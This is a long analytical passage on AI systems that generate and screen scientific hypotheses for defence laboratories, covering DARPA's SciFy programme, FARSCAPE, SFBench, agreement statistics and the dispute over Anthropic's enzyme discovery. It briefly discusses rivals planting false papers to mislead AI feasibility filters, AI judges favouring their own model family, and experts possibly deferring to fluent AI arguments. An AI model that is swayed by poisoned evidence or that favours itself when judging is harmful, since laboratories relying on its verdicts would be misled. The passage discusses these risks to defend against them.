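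A reasonable compromise is to state the requirement narrowly and leave the means open. For example, "Find a better carbide coating" excludes hypotheses about cooling the wing edge or changing its shape, while "Keep the wing edge from losing more than a millimetre in ten minutes at 2,000 °C" allows those as well as coatings.

The user must also decide what data to give the generator. The *Nature* papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Defence laboratories have decades of results from failed tests that were never available to public models, and supplying them would stop the generator from proposing coatings that have already failed. It would be wise to hold back some results, both good and bad. If the generator then proposes the coatings that worked more often than those that failed, the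 laboratory has some evidence of the generator's quality without running a new test.

Restricted data also create a security problem. A list of failed coatings reveals what a programme is trying to build, and so does the prompt. Both belong on a system approved for data of that sensitivity, under terms that forbid the supplier from training on them. The hypotheses need the same protection until someone has checked that they don't reveal the data. Running the generator once with public sources and once with restricted ones makes this check easier, because a hypothesis that appears in both runs probably does not depend on the restricted data.

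Bao and colleagues' results suggest that using models from several companies may add little variety, so varying the method may help more. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods, including prompts that pose an awkward counterfactual (suppose no carbide were available), further training on one field, and knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relations between things.

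*DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a system that recombines published ideas can at best fill gaps in existing knowledge. Its own system starts with a phenomenon, describes the process that produces it, and looks for general laws that govern such processes. It then builds an explanation in which the laws and the particular conditions together logically imply the phenomenon. In the paper's evaluation, the system's hypotheses scored significantly better than those from direct prompting, and the two with the highest scores led to working algorithms. But the evaluation covered only data science, and two hand-picked successes are weak evidence for the quality of the rest. One co-author works at China's Naval Aviation University, which is a small sign of Chinese military interest in such methods.

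The last choice is how many candidates to request. More candidates improve the odds that a good one is among them, but later candidates tend to repeat earlier ones. In the coating example, the filter accepted 40 of the 50 good candidates and 60 of the 950 wrong ones. Suppose a second batch of 1,000 contains only 300 new candidates, of which 3 are good. The same filter would accept about 2 good ones and 19 wrong ones. Precision would fall from 40% to about 11% because the base rate of good candidates is lower, even though the filter works as well as before. Each wrong coating it accepts can take a furnace place from a good one. A programme can therefore request candidates in batches, remove duplicates, and stop when a new batch adds little.

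### How generation fails

A long list of candidates can contain few distinct ideas. For example, a hundred coatings may all rely on the same protective oxide layer, and if that layer cracks under heating, they all fail. Step 6 of the Co-Scientist process can make this problem worse, because combining the best-ranked candidates makes the remaining ones more alike. The meta-review agent's feedback and the deliberately different proposals are meant to counteract this. To check, a reviewer can group the candidates by mechanism and count the groups, which measures variety better than counting the candidates.

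Another failure is an invented mechanism. A hypothesis might state that compound X "forms a self-healing boundary phase" at 1,800 °C and cite a real paper that mentions no such phase. Reviewers will find the fault only if they open the paper or ask for a number, such as the phase's melting point. Alkan and colleagues describe systems that check each step of the reasoning against a knowledge graph, which can catch some of these inventions. This check is weakest at the edge of a field, where the graph has few entries. Better fact-checking against experimental databases is also a stated priority for Co-Scientist and Robin.

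Some hypotheses are too vague to be proven wrong. For example, "Compound X may improve thermal stability through synergistic effects" is compatible with almost any furnace result. The format that Lin and colleagues use addresses this by requiring a stated law, stated conditions and a conclusion that follows from them. A reviewer can delete the law to check whether it is needed. If the conclusion still follows, the law is unnecessary.

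Known ideas presented as new are harder to detect. Alkan and colleagues call this a major concern and describe automatic checks that measure how much a hypothesis differs in meaning from published texts. A model can pass these checks by describing an old idea in unusual terms. The checks also cover only published work, a limit at the centre of a recent dispute.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

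On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running on its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Anthropic's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20.

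One agent noticed a regularly repeated stretch of DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes, in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then tested the finding. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate units of RNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not passed peer review.

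Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, including drafts of his dissertation. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, which he says he could not prove. He sees two possible explanations: information about his research reached the model through training, or people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He told CNN that he finds the second more plausible, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

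NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. The company accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the repeats and what they might mean. Yoon and colleagues add that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude finding the pattern by reading raw DNA. They say they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general.

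The transcripts are good evidence of how the agent found the pattern, but weaker evidence on Mestre's two explanations, because they don't record what the model absorbed in training, and the enzyme family and database were chosen before the agents started. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, notes that four of the six authors are senior specialists. That is compatible with the view of Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who sees a real shift because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

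The two groups' agreement makes the finding more likely to be real only if no information leaked from one to the other. A defence laboratory would often find this hard to check, because much of the relevant earlier work is classified, at home or abroad, and no literature search will find it. An honest entry under "novelty" would therefore name the databases searched and the date, and state that the search found no earlier publication. The dispute also gives laboratories reason to be cautious with commercial chatbots. Whatever happened in this case, Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results.

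### Measuring the quality of hypotheses

Early measurements relied on expert opinion. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had more than 100 researchers in language processing write ideas or review them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel than the human ones. But the LLM often repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct.

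In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. Reviewers then judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the LLM's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The models were weaker than today's, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the method is still relevant because a review of a written idea can miss faults that appear only when someone tries it.

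Few groups can afford 43 such projects, so researchers have looked for cheaper measurements. *Before the Action* (2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases in six scientific and analytical fields. For each case, its developers take a finished document by human experts and reconstruct what was known before the experts reached their conclusion. A model proposes hypotheses from this reconstruction alone, while the experts' hypothesis and evidence stay hidden as a reference. The developers check that the reconstruction is faithful to the original, contains enough to support the hidden hypothesis, and does not leak the conclusion or include later information.

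HypoArena then compares models' answers in pairs and combines the results into a ranking, using a statistical model related to Elo that also allows for ties. Scores against a fixed list of criteria help to explain the ranking. This method suits a buyer choosing between generators. A defence laboratory could build a private version from its own old reports, which public models are unlikely to have seen. But the ranking is relative, so the best model may still be poor. A hypothesis that experts had good reason to propose can also be false, so a model's rank does not show what share of its hypotheses would survive a test.

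The judges are another source of uncertainty. Alkan and colleagues note that earlier studies found fairly low agreement among expert reviewers, although detailed scoring guides and repeated rounds of review have improved it. Lin and colleagues report that most of their AI judges closely matched two of their three human experts, but three experts are too few to outweigh the much weaker agreement that Bao and colleagues found with thousands of scientists.

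### The record each hypothesis should carry

When a hypothesis leaves the generator, it needs a record that lets other people trace and test it. King calls for complete provenance, meaning a full account of where each result came from, and Zitnik wants AI to maintain a record that links every experimental result to the hypothesis behind it. For the coating, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
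|---|---|
| Claim | A 0.2 mm layer of compound X protects a carbon wing edge for ten minutes at 2,000 °C in thin air |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings of each model that proposed, criticised or ranked the claim |
| Prompt | Full text of the goal and of every later human instruction |
| Sources | Each document and dataset used, the passage that supports each step, and any restrictions |
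| Date | When the generator produced the claim, and the last day its literature search covered |
| Closest earlier work | The most similar result found, and the databases searched |
| History | Earlier versions, contests won and lost, and the number of candidates in the same batch |
| Refuting observation | Bare carbon visible on any of three samples before ten minutes have passed |

If a journal retracts a paper, or an analyst finds that a rival planted it, the laboratory can search the sources listed in the entries and pull every hypothesis that relied on it. The laboratory can also search for the output of a model version that turns out to have a fault. The full prompt and the dates would help settle a dispute like Mestre's, since they show how much direction people gave and what the model could have read.

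Someone must specify what observation would refute the hypothesis before the test begins. Otherwise the generator, or a hopeful scientist, can respond to a failed coating by narrowing the claim to eight minutes or 1,900 °C and calling the test a success. The narrower claim may be worth pursuing, but it is a new hypothesis and needs its own record. A hypothesis that doesn't specify a refuting observation should go back to the generator, because no furnace test could show it to be wrong.

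## Filtering the hypotheses for feasibility

The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) built a filter for DARPA's SciFy programme called FARSCAPE (Formal and Associative Reasoning for Scientific Claim Assessment and Proposition Evaluation). FARSCAPE splits a claim into parts, has AI agents investigate the parts, and combines what they find.

### How FARSCAPE reaches a verdict

GTRI's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026) describes these steps:

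1. A user enters a contested scientific or technical claim.
2. FARSCAPE splits it into sub-claims that agents can assess separately.
3. As many as 16 agents work in parallel. They search the literature, test the claim against established physics and other scientific principles, and build a formal chain of reasoning, in which each step has to follow from earlier ones.
4. A main agent criticises the findings, rechecks the evidence, reconciles contradictions, and judges how feasible the claim is and how much confidence that judgement deserves.
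5. The user receives a score between "highly infeasible" and "highly feasible", with the reasons, the main sources and a list of questions that the system could not resolve.

A human analyst oversees the agents' work and can inspect, challenge or redirect it, then check the verdict against the listed sources. GTRI describes no point at which FARSCAPE has to wait for the analyst, so neither of these is a review gate. A laboratory that wanted to add one should probably put it after step 2. If the system split the coating claim into sub-claims about melting point and oxidation, but included none about whether compound X sticks to carbon, a materials scientist could quickly spot the gap. Without that review, no agent would investigate whether the compound sticks, and the final score would still look complete.

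Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* describes the division of labour a little differently: the agents gather evidence, rank its importance and evaluate the original claim, and FARSCAPE then compares their results. A buyer should ask which account is right, because agents that all assess the whole claim can expose one another's mistakes, but if only one agent handles a sub-claim, only the main agent or the analyst can catch its error.

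Combining the findings is also harder than it looks. A claim that needs all its parts to be true can be no more probable than the least probable part, but how much less probable it is depends on how the parts are related. If five necessary parts each have a probability of 80% and are independent, the claim has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one underlying fact decides all five, the probability is 80%. A system that always multiplied would therefore give a claim a lower score just because it had split the claim into more parts. GTRI says that FARSCAPE answers in probabilities, but does not give the rule for combining them.

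Tests of other systems suggest that this last step is a weak point. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) found that models were better at producing plausible individual steps than at reaching correct overall conclusions. When they had to combine many sources into one answer, their accuracy rarely exceeded 30%. Newer models may do better, but an analyst with little time should still start with the main agent's reasoning.

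### A claim about a ten-volt battery

*Scientific American* gives an example from SciFy's first round of tests: additives containing fluorine, in a liquid electrolyte, "enable Li-ion battery chemistries to cycle up to 10 V". The electrolyte carries lithium ions between a battery's electrodes. An ordinary lithium-ion cell runs at about 3.7 V, and the energy it stores is its charge multiplied by its voltage. A 10 V cell with the same charge would therefore store about 2.7 times as much energy, which could make drones lighter or let them fly farther.

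The table's middle column follows GTRI's description. The right-hand column is an illustration based on textbook chemistry, not FARSCAPE's output. *Scientific American* does not report what FARSCAPE or the human experts concluded about this claim.

| Step | Documented | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A user enters it | The user means a single cell, since three ordinary cells in series already exceed 10 V |
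| Split | FARSCAPE produces sub-claims | (a) Some pair of electrodes can deliver about 10 V. (b) An electrolyte with fluorine additives survives that voltage. (c) The cell survives repeated charging. (d) The additives make the difference |
| Literature | Agents search it | They find fluorine-containing electrolytes for cells of about 5 V, but none near 10 V |
| Physical principles | Agents test the claim against them | A cell's voltage is the difference between its electrodes' potentials. Even lithium and fluorine, an extreme pair, give only about 5.9 V |
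| Formal reasoning | Agents build a chain | The claim needs all four parts, and (a) fails, so the claim fails |
| Reconciliation | The main agent resolves contradictions | Papers disagree about the benefits of fluorine, but this affects only (b) and cannot rescue (a) |
| Output | Score, reasons, sources and open questions | "Highly infeasible". Did the claimant mean one cell or several? |

The analyst would help most here by asking the claimant that last question. If "10 V" refers to three cells in series, the voltage is ordinary and the verdict reverses.

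Kang Xu, who led a team at the Army Research Laboratory, said in a statement quoted by R&D World that the literature contains evidence both for and against fluorine as an ingredient of interphases, the thin layers that form where electrodes meet the electrolyte. His team concluded that how the ingredients are arranged usually matters, as well as which ones are present. A main agent that counted papers on each side would miss the role of arrangement.

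GTRI does not say how its main agent settles such conflicts, but *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a procedure for a similar system. When branches of a search contradict each other, the system selects the one with more direct evidence, more reliable sources and fewer unsupported assumptions. If the conflict remains, it lists the unresolved conditions and requests another search. For fluorine, another search would be better, because both sets of papers may be right, but about different interphases.

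### Other ways to build a filter

The SciFy team led by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) is building a collection of tools, and its system chooses which to use on each claim. One tool splits claims into parts. *Scientific American* illustrates the approach with a rival's claim to have self-repairing armour. The armour has to stay solid in the tropics as well as the Arctic, so if the literature or a simulation shows that the material would melt on a hot day, the claim is infeasible. According to UMBC News' *UMBC team leads research into AI tools that can assess the feasibility*, the analysis is strongly iterative. Iteration gives the system a chance to find a missing sub-claim, but it also adds a choice of tool that can go wrong, since a claim about melting needs a different tool from a claim about cost.

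A filter can also run code or a simulation before it judges a hypothesis. DARPA's 2024 call for proposals, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)*, asks for this ability, which helps when a claim depends on a number that nobody has published. But it does not guarantee good verdicts. *Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) tested whether systems that searched the literature or wrote code could tell feasible materials science claims from infeasible ones. None exceeded 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, although an expert check suggested that nearly all the claims could be judged correctly.

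Simulation also takes time. In SciFy's first round, teams had 48 hours for more than 200 claims, or about 14 minutes per claim if a system took them one at a time. *FermiLink* (2026) reports that its agent for running scientific simulations usually reasons for less than half an hour, but that some simulations take days on many computers. A filter therefore has to choose which claims to simulate.

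*SimulRAG* (2025) offers a rule for choosing which claims to simulate. The system generates several answers to a question, splits them into small claims and estimates its confidence in each. It simulates a claim only if its confidence is below a threshold and the claim is within the simulator's range. This saves computation, but the system never simulates the wrong claims it is confident in. After a simulation, it sets its confidence to 1, as if the simulator could not be wrong.

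The simplest design is to have a language model score each hypothesis directly. In *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) used one prompt with a definition of feasibility, a scale from −2 to +2 and two worked examples. In one example, the claim that gallium toughens an iron alloy gets −2, because gallium melts at about 30 °C, spreads along the boundaries between the metal's grains and makes the alloy brittle. They also requested links to sources, but the model could not search the web, so any link it gave came from memory and a reviewer would need to open it.

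When Costello and colleagues ran three OpenAI models three times each, the scores agreed closely between runs (0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but consistent scores can still be wrong. The prompt also requires the model to combine different interpretations of an ambiguous claim into one score, weighted by how likely each is. If "10 V" were equally likely to mean one cell (−2) or several (+2), the combined score would be 0, which the scale defines as no strong argument either way, even though there would be a strong argument under each interpretation. A filter should therefore report separate scores for interpretations that lead to different verdicts.

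### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

A direct score relies on what the model writes. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which users do not normally see. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (August 2026), Rajwal, Das and Ghosal of the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested whether these probabilities identify good hypotheses better than the model's written judgement.

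They used 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, a model received the scientific background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, of which only one was the paper's own. GPT-5 saw all 16 together and had to name the five most plausible in order. Seven smaller models, whose inner workings anyone can download, saw one hypothesis at a time and did not have to judge anything. The researchers measured how much the text of each hypothesis surprised the model:

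*S* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | all the text before it)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the hypothesis, and a lower *S* means less surprise. *S* would be 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if every token had a probability of 0.1. A second version used the model's raw output for each token, before conversion into probabilities.

| Method | Right hypothesis first | Right one in top five | Top five, materials science only |
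|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% | 41.7% | 57.5% |
| Seven models, probabilities | 33.1% | 62.1% | 43.5% |
| Seven models, raw outputs | 32.8% | 59.4% | 44.1% |

Overall, ranking by the probabilities put the right hypothesis first about twice as often as GPT-5 did. One of the smallest models reached 53.1% with raw outputs, but this was the best of 14 combinations, chosen after the results were known. Another model managed only 13.5% with the same method. In physics and materials science, which matter most for many weapons, GPT-5 did slightly better. Rajwal and colleagues attribute these differences to chance, since there were only 110 to 125 papers per discipline. Still, the gap in the last column is about 14 percentage points, and a laboratory that tests a shortlist needs the right hypothesis on the list more than it needs it ranked first. Someone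 should repeat the comparison with more materials papers.

Rajwal and colleagues' comparison with random ordering makes GPT-5 look worse than it was. They report that GPT-5 ranked the right hypothesis above a wrong one in 37.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random ordering. But GPT-5 named only five hypotheses, and they counted the right one as last whenever it was not among those five. Random choice under the same rule would score about 27%.

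The larger problem is that the probabilities may not measure feasibility. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may read better than the alternatives, and Rajwal and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect familiar wording. The test also counted only the hypothesis a paper had proposed as correct, though a plausible alternative might also have been feasible. A defence laboratory could use the method as a second opinion, since a small model needs little computing power and can run on an isolated classified computer, but it would be unwise to reject an unusual hypothesis because a model gave its text a low probability.

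### Repeating the assessment as science changes

Costello and colleagues argue that every feasibility score needs a date, because a new technology can make an infeasible claim feasible. Living Deep Research (LIDR), GTRI's extension to FARSCAPE, repeats an assessment daily, weekly or monthly. It can also send a single agent to check a fast-moving part of the question instead of repeating the whole analysis.

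It makes sense to repeat the part of the assessment that determined the verdict. In the battery illustration, a better electrolyte would not change the score, because the claim fails on the voltage that electrodes can deliver. If the filter rejected a coating because nobody could make the compound pure enough, a monthly search for new purification methods would be worthwhile. After each search, the main agent should reconsider the whole claim, since a new method might leave trace impurities that weaken the coating.

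A score can also change because the supplier has updated the model. A laboratory can check for this by running the new model on the old evidence. If the score still changes, the update caused the change.

### Tech Council in a Box

GTRI is also helping DARPA develop Tech Council in a Box, an unfinished tool for screening the agency's incoming research proposals. Clayton Kerce, who leads the development of FARSCAPE, says the tool uses the same reasoning engine as FARSCAPE and compares it to having an expert review council on call. It is meant to give the human user context from outside the proposal, possible technical risks, earlier work on the subject, and questions that a programme manager would ask. The user is then supposed to think critically about them.

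This role is more modest than scoring, and safer, because a programme manager can check a reference to earlier work or put a question to the applicant. A low score with no stated obstacle gives them little to examine. The plan could still fail if the risks are mostly departures from standard practice. DARPA's SciFy call excludes research that mainly leads to "evolutionary improvements", so at least some of the proposals DARPA wants will look risky because they depart from standard practice.

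### How a filter fails

AI judges seem to prefer standard methods. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, each make 200 comparisons between research proposals from two systems. One system lost on feasibility 148 times with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge and 161 times with Claude Opus 4.8. In a keyword search of 270 explanations for these losses, the judges credited the winner with simple or standard resources in more than 80% and described the losing proposal as infeasible, impossible or impractical in only one. The judges were apparently rating how easy the work would be.

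A defence filter with this fault would reject hypotheses for complexity or unfamiliar equipment without identifying a physical limit. A laboratory can reduce the fault by scoring cost separately and requiring reviewers to give a specific obstacle, such as a law of physics or a measurement, for every rejection. Many unusual but feasible coatings would then remain under consideration, marked as more expensive.

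Missing or classified literature causes a different error, because a filter that sees only part of the evidence may do worse than one that sees none. Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, gave five models 615 materials science claims, with varying amounts of evidence from the papers behind them. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 67% of the claims correctly without any evidence. When it also saw half the descriptions of the experiments, but no results, its accuracy fell to 48%. With half the results instead of the descriptions, its accuracy was 69%. GPT-5.1 was barely affected. The models rarely checked whether the evidence tested the claim, and tended to rely on whatever partial evidence they had.

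A confident verdict with few sources and no open questions is a warning sign. A laboratory can check whether the verdict depends too heavily on a single document by removing one document at a time and seeing whether the score changes sharply. The filter should also distinguish between finding no evidence and finding evidence against a hypothesis. Where restricted results exist, someone with clearance should add them, including the measurements as well as the test plans. Including a critic in the system may also help. In a user study in *Deep Research in Physical Sciences* (2026), a system with a planner, workers and a critic kept closer to the supplied evidence than its competitor did, especially where that evidence was sparse.

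Sixteen agents that run on one model may all make the same mistake. If *n* agents assess the same question and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent agents:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 16 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the result is just under 2. Quick agreement is the sign of this fault, particularly if several agents rely on the same unstated assumption or wrong citation. GTRI can run FARSCAPE on various AI models, but it chooses them by question, time and cost. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that changing the supplier adds little independence anyway. Calculations, simulations and databases of measurements help more. Costello and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour systems built on their own family of models, which is a reason not to use one family for both the generator and the filter.

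A rival could exploit several of these faults by planting false papers, for example a series of studies in which a useless additive works or a promising one fails. No one seems to have published a test of a feasibility filter against planted papers, but Mohammadi and colleagues' finding that models try to accommodate whatever evidence they receive suggests that such papers could mislead one. Honest errors can also spread. UMBC News describes a study of toxic flame retardants in black plastic that received wide coverage before anyone found a mistake that had greatly exaggerated the risk.

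Planted papers would work best on claims that no basic principle can settle. In the battery illustration, a hundred false papers would not change the 5.9 V figure, but five might change the verdict on whether an additive survives at 5 V. Signs of planting would be a score that depends on a small group of recent papers with overlapping authors and no raw data, or one that shifts suddenly after a scheduled re-run. The filter can count independent laboratories instead of papers and recalculate the score without the suspicious group. If the verdict then changes, a laboratory should repeat the key measurement itself before it accepts or abandons the hypothesis.

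## Testing the filter against experts

Researchers usually test a filter by asking subject-matter experts (scientists in the relevant field) to score a sample of claims, then measuring how closely the filter agrees with them. Running an experiment on every hypothesis the filter scores would be the most direct test, but laboratories use filters because they can't run that many experiments.

### Measuring agreement

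A simple percentage can mislead. If 50 coatings in a pool of 1,000 would work, a filter that rejects everything agrees with a perfectly informed expert on 95% of them and finds nothing. Researchers therefore use kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of claims on which the raters agree. *C* is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same totals of yes and no verdicts but assigned them to claims at random. Suppose an expert and a filter each call half the claims feasible. By chance, both would say yes to 25% of the claims and no to another 25%, so *C* is 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The filter that rejects every coating gets 0 because *A* and *C* are both 95%.

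SciFy, the DARPA programme behind FARSCAPE, uses five levels, from −2 (95% confident that the claim is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident that it is feasible). Ordinary kappa would treat a disagreement between +1 and +2 as being as bad as one between −2 and +2. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight, and the most common version squares them:

*κ* = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

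If both raters spread their scores evenly over the five levels, the average squared gap expected by chance is 4. Two very different filters can then get the same kappa:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | One level off on 80% of claims, such as +1 instead of +2 | Swaps −2 and +2 on 5% of claims, otherwise perfect |
| Average squared gap | 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 |
| Kappa with squared gaps | 0.80 | 0.80 |
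| Kappa with plain gaps | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Yes and no reversed | Never | On one in eight of the claims that deserve −2 or +2 |

Filter A is slightly overcautious or overconfident, while filter B rejects some of the best hypotheses with complete confidence. A buyer who receives only a kappa cannot tell the two filters apart, and should ask for the full table of filter scores against expert scores and the weights used to calculate the kappa.

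### SciFy's goals and first result

DARPA set SciFy's goals in March 2024. The programme lasts 32 months and has three rounds, called sprints, each with its own subject and a test at the end.

| Sprint | Subject | Test in month | Goal for weighted kappa | Goal for breaking claims into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Materials science | 12 | 0.4 or more | 80% |
| 2 | Artificial intelligence | 22 | 0.6 or more | 90% |
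| 3 | Quantum computing | 32 | 0.8 or more | 95% |

The last column combines correctness (do the steps make sense?) with completeness (are any missing?). In every sprint, a system must also outperform the best current AI approaches, which the test team selects beforehand. This condition is at least as useful to a buyer as the kappa goals. A general model with a good prompt may now reach a kappa of 0.4, which looked ambitious in 2024, and if so, there is little reason to pay for a specialised system.

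The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory runs the tests, and DARPA does not let it develop a competing system. But the subject changes whenever the goal rises. A team that scores 0.45 on materials and 0.6 on AI may have improved its system, or it may have found the AI claims easier. DARPA intends the subjects to become more complex, but measuring progress would require repeating the materials test.

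*Scientific American* reported in May 2026 that all teams in the first sprint reached "moderate" agreement with the materials experts, which was DARPA's goal. The word is vague, however. On the most common scale for kappa, moderate means 0.41 to 0.60, which fits the goal of 0.4, but on a stricter scale that Mary McHugh published in 2012, most of that range is weak. GTRI described itself in September as a top performer but gave no scores. DARPA was still evaluating the AI sprint in May, with quantum computing to follow, and no results from either seem to be public as of early October 2026.

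Clayton Kerce of GTRI recalled that experts in the first sprint changed their own assessment 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis, though DARPA had not yet compiled the official figures. Kerce attributes this to the AI connecting more information than a person can hold in mind, but the experts may also have deferred to a fluent argument. A third expert who has seen neither the AI's analysis nor the first verdict could help to distinguish these explanations, and an experiment would settle the question. Until then, a programme should calculate agreement from the scores experts gave before they saw the AI's output, because a persuasive filter would otherwise raise kappa by changing the experts' scores.

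### SFBench and how far experts agree

The first sprint also produced a public test set, SFBench, which Costello and colleagues at the Applied Physics Laboratory released in June 2026. It contains 197 claims: 61 on lightweight aerospace alloys, 60 on thin-film semiconductors, 47 on lithium-ion batteries and 29 on a family of superconductors called A15. One claim is that experimenters have made an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum that superconducts at up to 5.18 K. This claim gets −2, because iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at that temperature, and magnetism tends to break up the pairs of electrons that carry a superconducting current.

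Ten materials scientists wrote the claims, in four steps:

1. In training sessions they tried out claims on an AI model and varied the wording and difficulty. They were looking for claims that current models find hard but experts agree on.
2. Each scientist wrote claims alone, with a score and an explanation, and then removed ambiguities. An instruction such as "at low temperature" had to become a number. Less than 10% of the claims started from an AI's draft.
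3. A second scientist scored each claim and sent questions and suggestions to its author.
4. Where one had scored a claim as feasible and the other as infeasible, the author revised the text, and the score too if the feedback warranted it. The second scientist then scored the claim again.

Weighted kappa between the two scientists was 0.56 after step 3 and 0.74 after step 4. Because the claims are spread roughly evenly over the five levels, these values correspond to typical gaps of about 1.3 levels and 1 level. Some of the improvement came from clearer wording and some, presumably, from authors giving way to a colleague. A laboratory that asks two specialists about an unrevised claim should therefore expect agreement closer to 0.56, or lower, since the authors had chosen claims they thought a colleague could judge.

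Disagreement among experts also limits how well a filter can score. Suppose each expert's score is the true value plus an independent error, and two experts agree with a kappa of *r*. A filter that always gave the true value would reach a kappa of only about 2*r* / (1 + *r*) with either of them. For *r* = 0.74 this is 0.85, and for *r* = 0.56 it is 0.72. If experts on quantum computing agree no better than the materials scientists did at first, no honest system could reach SciFy's final goal of 0.8 when compared with a single expert. Comparing the system with the average of several experts' scores would raise the limit.

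Costello and colleagues used the OpenAI models o1, o3 and GPT-5 as a baseline. Kappa rose with each newer model but stayed below the experts' agreement with one another. GPT-5, the newest, dates from August 2025, so the gap may have closed since. The experts had also tuned the claims to be difficult for AI, so although the benchmark ranks systems well, it is a poor predictor of how often a system will be right about ordinary claims.

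The experts found it much easier to write difficult infeasible claims than difficult feasible ones. For an infeasible claim, they could raise the share of one element in an alloy until the metal turned brittle, then claim that someone had used it where it had to bend. New feasible claims tended to be either obviously feasible or impossible to agree on without an experiment. SFBench is therefore weakest on hypotheses that look doubtful but turn out to be right. Researchers most want to keep these, yet a filter could discard nearly all of them and still do well on the test.

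A system can also score a claim correctly for the wrong reason, so experts grade each explanation by hand, from 1 to 5, for correctness and for completeness. A grade *S* is converted to (*S* − 1) / 4, and averaging over all claims gives a score between 0 and 1 for each measure. The two scores are combined as a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one, so correctness of 0.9 and completeness of 0.5 give 0.64. A system that earned a 4 on both measures for every explanation would score only 75%, which would miss SciFy's first goal of 80% if DARPA counts in the same way.

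One decisive reason is enough for a complete argument that a claim is infeasible, but a complete argument for feasibility has to cover every aspect the expert considers crucial. A filter can therefore earn full marks for rejections with much less work, so a buyer should look at the grades for accepted claims separately.

### Matter-of-Fact and the two kinds of accuracy

Before SFBench, the closest public test was Matter-of-Fact, which Jansen and colleagues published in 2025. It has about 8,400 claims and is more than forty times as large as SFBench, because a language model wrote the claims. The researchers took 500 recent papers on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials, gave the model the full text of each, and asked for pairs of claims, one true and one false or infeasible. The wording had to be neutral, so that a phrase such as "does not" would not reveal the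 answer. Each claim carries the date of its paper, and a system may use only information from before that date, so it has to predict the result.

Half the claims are true and half are false, so guessing would score 50%, and the best system's accuracy of 72% is equivalent to a kappa of 0.44. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the pattern of their errors is still instructive.

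| System | All claims | True claims | False claims | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, claim only | 65% | 89% | 40% | $1 |
| o4-mini, examples and literature search | 71% | 60% | 82% | $27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples | 72% | 87% | 56% | $44 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples and literature search | 71% | 64% | 77% | $76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples and code | 63% | 75% | 50% | $173 |

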